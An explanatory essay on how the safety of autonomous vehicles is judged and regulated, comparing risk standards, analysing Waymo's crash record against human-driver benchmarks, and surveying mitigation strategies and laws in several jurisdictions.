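Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that autonomous vehicles must beat human driving statistics, but that this is not enough. Those statistics include a lot of illegal and careless driving, and society expects drivers to take care. They also require that the car not take unreasonable risks and that its maker be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

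The safety standard ISO 21448 also aims for the absence of unreasonable risk. One of its annexes turns this aim into a calculation, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. Engineers set a limit on harm, such as collisions per hour, and accept the system only if they can show with a chosen confidence that its expected harm is below the limit. They split the rate of harm into how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the system fails in it. The method comes from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, whose single-lane example appeared earlier.

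Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane every 50 hours, and the limit for collisions with these vehicles is one in 10⁷ hours. To meet that limit, the car can collide in at most 5 of every million encounters. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 600,000 separate encounters without a collision. That would take about 30 million hours of driving on ordinary roads, but engineers can collect the encounters from recordings without the uneventful hours. If they have only 95 percent confidence in the 50-hour figure as well, they can have at least 90 percent confidence in the combined result.

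The calculation is useful only if the limit is sound, and the standard doesn't set a limit. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* also criticises the standard for being vague about how engineers should translate a limit for the whole car into limits for its components.

Some risks can't be judged against a maximum error rate. Mobileye distinguishes perception, where two people will agree whether there was a car in front, from driving decisions, where they may disagree. On a residential street with parked cars on both sides, the safest car would crawl in case a child ran out, but it would block traffic, and no human drives that slowly. Mobileye wants regulators to define how much risk is reasonable, as they partly do with speed limits.

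A car can also have an excellent average safety record and still fail in a pattern that most people would find unacceptable. In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but all the remaining victims die because the cars roll through stop signs. Waymo's school-bus recall is a milder real case. Its cars had hit nobody, so a casualty count would not have justified changing the software.

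### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, and also sober people who drive poorly.

Nobody knows the crash rate of such drivers. Waymo uses a similar model, a driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger, to judge how well its software avoids collisions. Waymo says it can't turn this into a crash rate because there is no data on how many miles people drive in that state. Engineers therefore have to compare the car with the model one encounter at a time. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, they can calculate whether an attentive driver would have stopped in time.

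In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Because the test includes only situations in which a human driver crashed, it shows whether the software repeats human mistakes but can't reveal new ones.

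### Five standards, one car

The same fleet can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose that over the distance a fleet drives, average human drivers would kill 100 people and careful, competent drivers would kill 60. The fleet kills 80, so it is safer than average drivers but less safe than careful, competent ones. Fifteen of the 80 are pedestrians at unlit crossings, where average drivers would have killed five, and the operator could avoid most of those 15 deaths by keeping the cars off such roads at night.

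| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths than average drivers | deploy | 80 is less than 100 |
| No group at higher risk | don't deploy | 15 pedestrians instead of 5 |
| Deploy early | deploy | 20 lives saved now, and more as the cars improve |
| No unreasonable risk | not yet | one avoidable cause accounts for many deaths |
| Careful and competent driver | don't deploy | 80 is more than 60 |

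If the operator keeps the cars off those roads at night, the fleet kills about 65 people, where average drivers would kill 95 and careful ones perhaps 57. With the same detector, the fleet then passes every test except the last.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's driverless cars have the longest public record to test against these standards. For its 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo publishes how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

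| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| a serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges are calculated from those counts and treat the human figures as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

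The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo's cars had 15. For injury crashes with pedestrians the figures are 93 and 7, and for those with cyclists they are 65 and 9. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88, and these make up almost half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars had.

Most of those are probably cases of someone else driving into a Waymo. Teoh and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars only 40 percent less often than into human-driven ones. The range for the second figure runs from 65 percent fewer to 3 percent more, so there may be no difference. There is no sign that braking for objects that aren't there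 has made Waymo's cars more likely than others to be hit from behind.

For its human benchmark, Waymo counts passenger vehicles in police crash reports from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes relative to the benchmark would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag figures show the same 82 percent reduction without a correction, which suggests that the correction isn't creating the result.

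Critics and supporters can both misjudge crash rates by mixing up units. A typical crash involves almost two vehicles, so the United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the fair comparison is with 3.3, and using 1.9 makes Waymo's cars look worse than they are.

Newer cars also crash less, which could account for part of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study that addressed this over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than for drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain very little of the difference. Waymo collaborated on the study with the insurer Swiss Re.

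Two peer-reviewed studies listed by Waymo, both led by its own researchers, also found lower crash rates than for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that over 7.1 million miles, the rate of injury crashes was 80 percent lower and the rate of police-reported crashes 55 percent lower. The other study, covering 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in crashes at junctions.

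### What an independent count found

Teoh and colleagues counted crashes themselves but relied on Waymo's figures for distance. During the years they studied, operators had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while people often don't call the police after a minor bump. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes of driverless and supervised cars from several companies and kept the 22 percent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, which is 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 percent range of 0.25 to 0.40.

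That is strong evidence overall, but not for every group or city. Waymo's cars had three such crashes with cyclists, 1.19 times the human rate, with a range from 0.38 to 3.69. They had one with a pedestrian, with a range from 0.03 to 1.69. In Austin their crash rate was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but over very few miles. This data is too limited to check the European recommendation that no group should face a higher risk. Waymo's newer figures cover five times the distance and are much better evidence that cyclists and pedestrians benefit.

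Judging from written descriptions is subjective, and the paper had not passed peer review as of July 2026. Almost half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

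### Can anyone judge deaths yet?

Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether their fatal crash rate differs from that of human drivers. In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so equally safe fleets would have averaged about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had none, but so would about a third of equally safe fleets.

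At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo reports three crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance but doesn't publish how many were fatal, so the number could be anywhere from zero to three. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes 15 percent of the time, but would have none only 1 time in 400. Waymo says it will report deaths separately once it has driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result.

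The expected toll also depends on the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, we would expect three or four deaths over Waymo's distance instead of six fatal crashes, because the national rate counts deaths, not every vehicle involved.

Waymo's record therefore meets the German standard for injuries on the city streets where its cars drive, but not yet for deaths. The record isn't direct evidence of whether the cars meet the British standard. But they probably cause fewer injuries than careful drivers would, because their 82 percent reduction is far larger than the 28 percent by which sober drivers did better than average in the example above. The record combines many versions of the software and leaves out freeways, where closed construction zones led to Waymo's recalls, and none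 of the cities has much snow.

### What can a developer do about the errors that remain?

The simplest way to make a car safer without improving its detector is to restrict its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to drive itself. BMW's system, for example, drives only in motorway traffic jams, where there are few pedestrians and closing speeds are low. If half of a robotaxi's serious failures happen in the worst 5 percent of its hours, such as heavy rain at night, parking it during those hours cuts its failure rate per hour driven by 47 percent.

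This works only if the operator or the car detects when conditions change. An operator can check the weather forecast and call the fleet back, but the car has to detect a sudden fog bank or a flooded road by itself, and detecting that its view is poor is a perception task with its own errors.

Driving more slowly gives the detector more chances to see a pedestrian in time to stop. Suppose a pedestrian becomes visible 25 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h the car needs 21 metres to stop, so a detector running at ten frames a second has about three frames in which to see her in time. At 30 km/h the car needs 9 metres, and the detector has about 19 frames. If a miss has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next frame, the detector misses her in all of those frames about once in 600 encounters at 50 km/h and once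 in 3,300 at 30 km/h. If the detector can never see her, slowing down only makes the impact less severe.

Stopping when channels disagree turns a possible collision into a delay, but the car can end up stopping too often. If two independent channels each miss 1 object in 500 and the car meets 100 relevant objects an hour, they disagree about once every two and a half hours. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, that is 8,000 times a day. The car should therefore slow down first and stop only if the disagreement lasts and matters for its path.

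Where the car stops also matters, because stopping in a live lane can cause a crash. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the goal as a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder, which the car has to reach within a limited time without becoming dangerous on the way. According to the review, the logic for switching between redundant systems also adds complexity and can itself fail. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that the Safety Shell doesn't choose the least harmful option when every option is dangerous.

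Preventing collisions can make a vehicle drive too passively. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a layer of fixed rules that checks the path chosen by a neural network and replaces it if it looks unsafe. In simulation, this cut collisions by 95 percent but made overly passive driving 29.5 percent more frequent.

**Expanding in stages** limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt. By the 3/*p* rule, a fleet that gets through a year without a serious failure may still have an average rate as high as three a year. Doubling the fleet would raise that upper limit to six a year, and making it ten times larger would raise it to 30. The company can learn faster from injuries and airbag deployments, which are much more common than deaths. However, Koopman and Widen warn that minor crashes may not predict rare events that affect many cars at once, such as a faulty update or a power cut that turns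 off traffic lights.

Recalls remove a fault after it appears, so the harm depends on how many cars are driving in the meantime. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes a collision once in 100,000 hours, and the company needs two weeks to find and fix it. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have about three such collisions in that time, and a fleet of 100,000 would have 280. The large fleet would discover the fault within hours, while the small one would need about five days. It makes sense to balance fast discovery against fewer collisions by sending each update to a small part of the fleet first.

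### What does the law require?

American federal law doesn't require a company to show any error rate before it puts a driverless car on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that the standards don't address automated driving systems, so an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals can comply however often its detector is wrong. A vehicle without those controls, such as Zoox's, needs an exemption.

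Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how far their cars drive. Since June 2025, they have had to report minor crashes only when the damage exceeds a threshold closer to the one for police reports. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report monthly mileage for each location, because outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a company that doesn't publish its mileage. The states decide who may operate. California issues separate permits for testing, driverless operation and paid rides, and a law Texas passed in 2025 requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles.

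In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The figure is roughly half the human rate in Germany, where 4 deaths per billion kilometres equals about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 50 km/h. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis that just met it would kill 73 people a year. Demonstrating that rate through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, almost three times as many hours as Waymo's cars have driven. As adopted, the regulation covered only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of a type a year.

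UN rules apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, though not in the United States. UN Regulation 157, for systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver looks away, requires the car to avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could have avoided. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general. The draft relies on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, tests, and monitoring after launch. It doesn't set a maximum error rate for detectors.

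Britain's 2024 act makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government plans to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027 and has created permits that let passenger services start before then.

Chinese cities license robotaxis in stages, first for tests with a person on board, then for tests without one, and then for paid rides. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved the country's first two private car models that let the driver look away from the road, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for certain fast roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Both approvals apply only under narrow conditions, much like BMW's in Germany.
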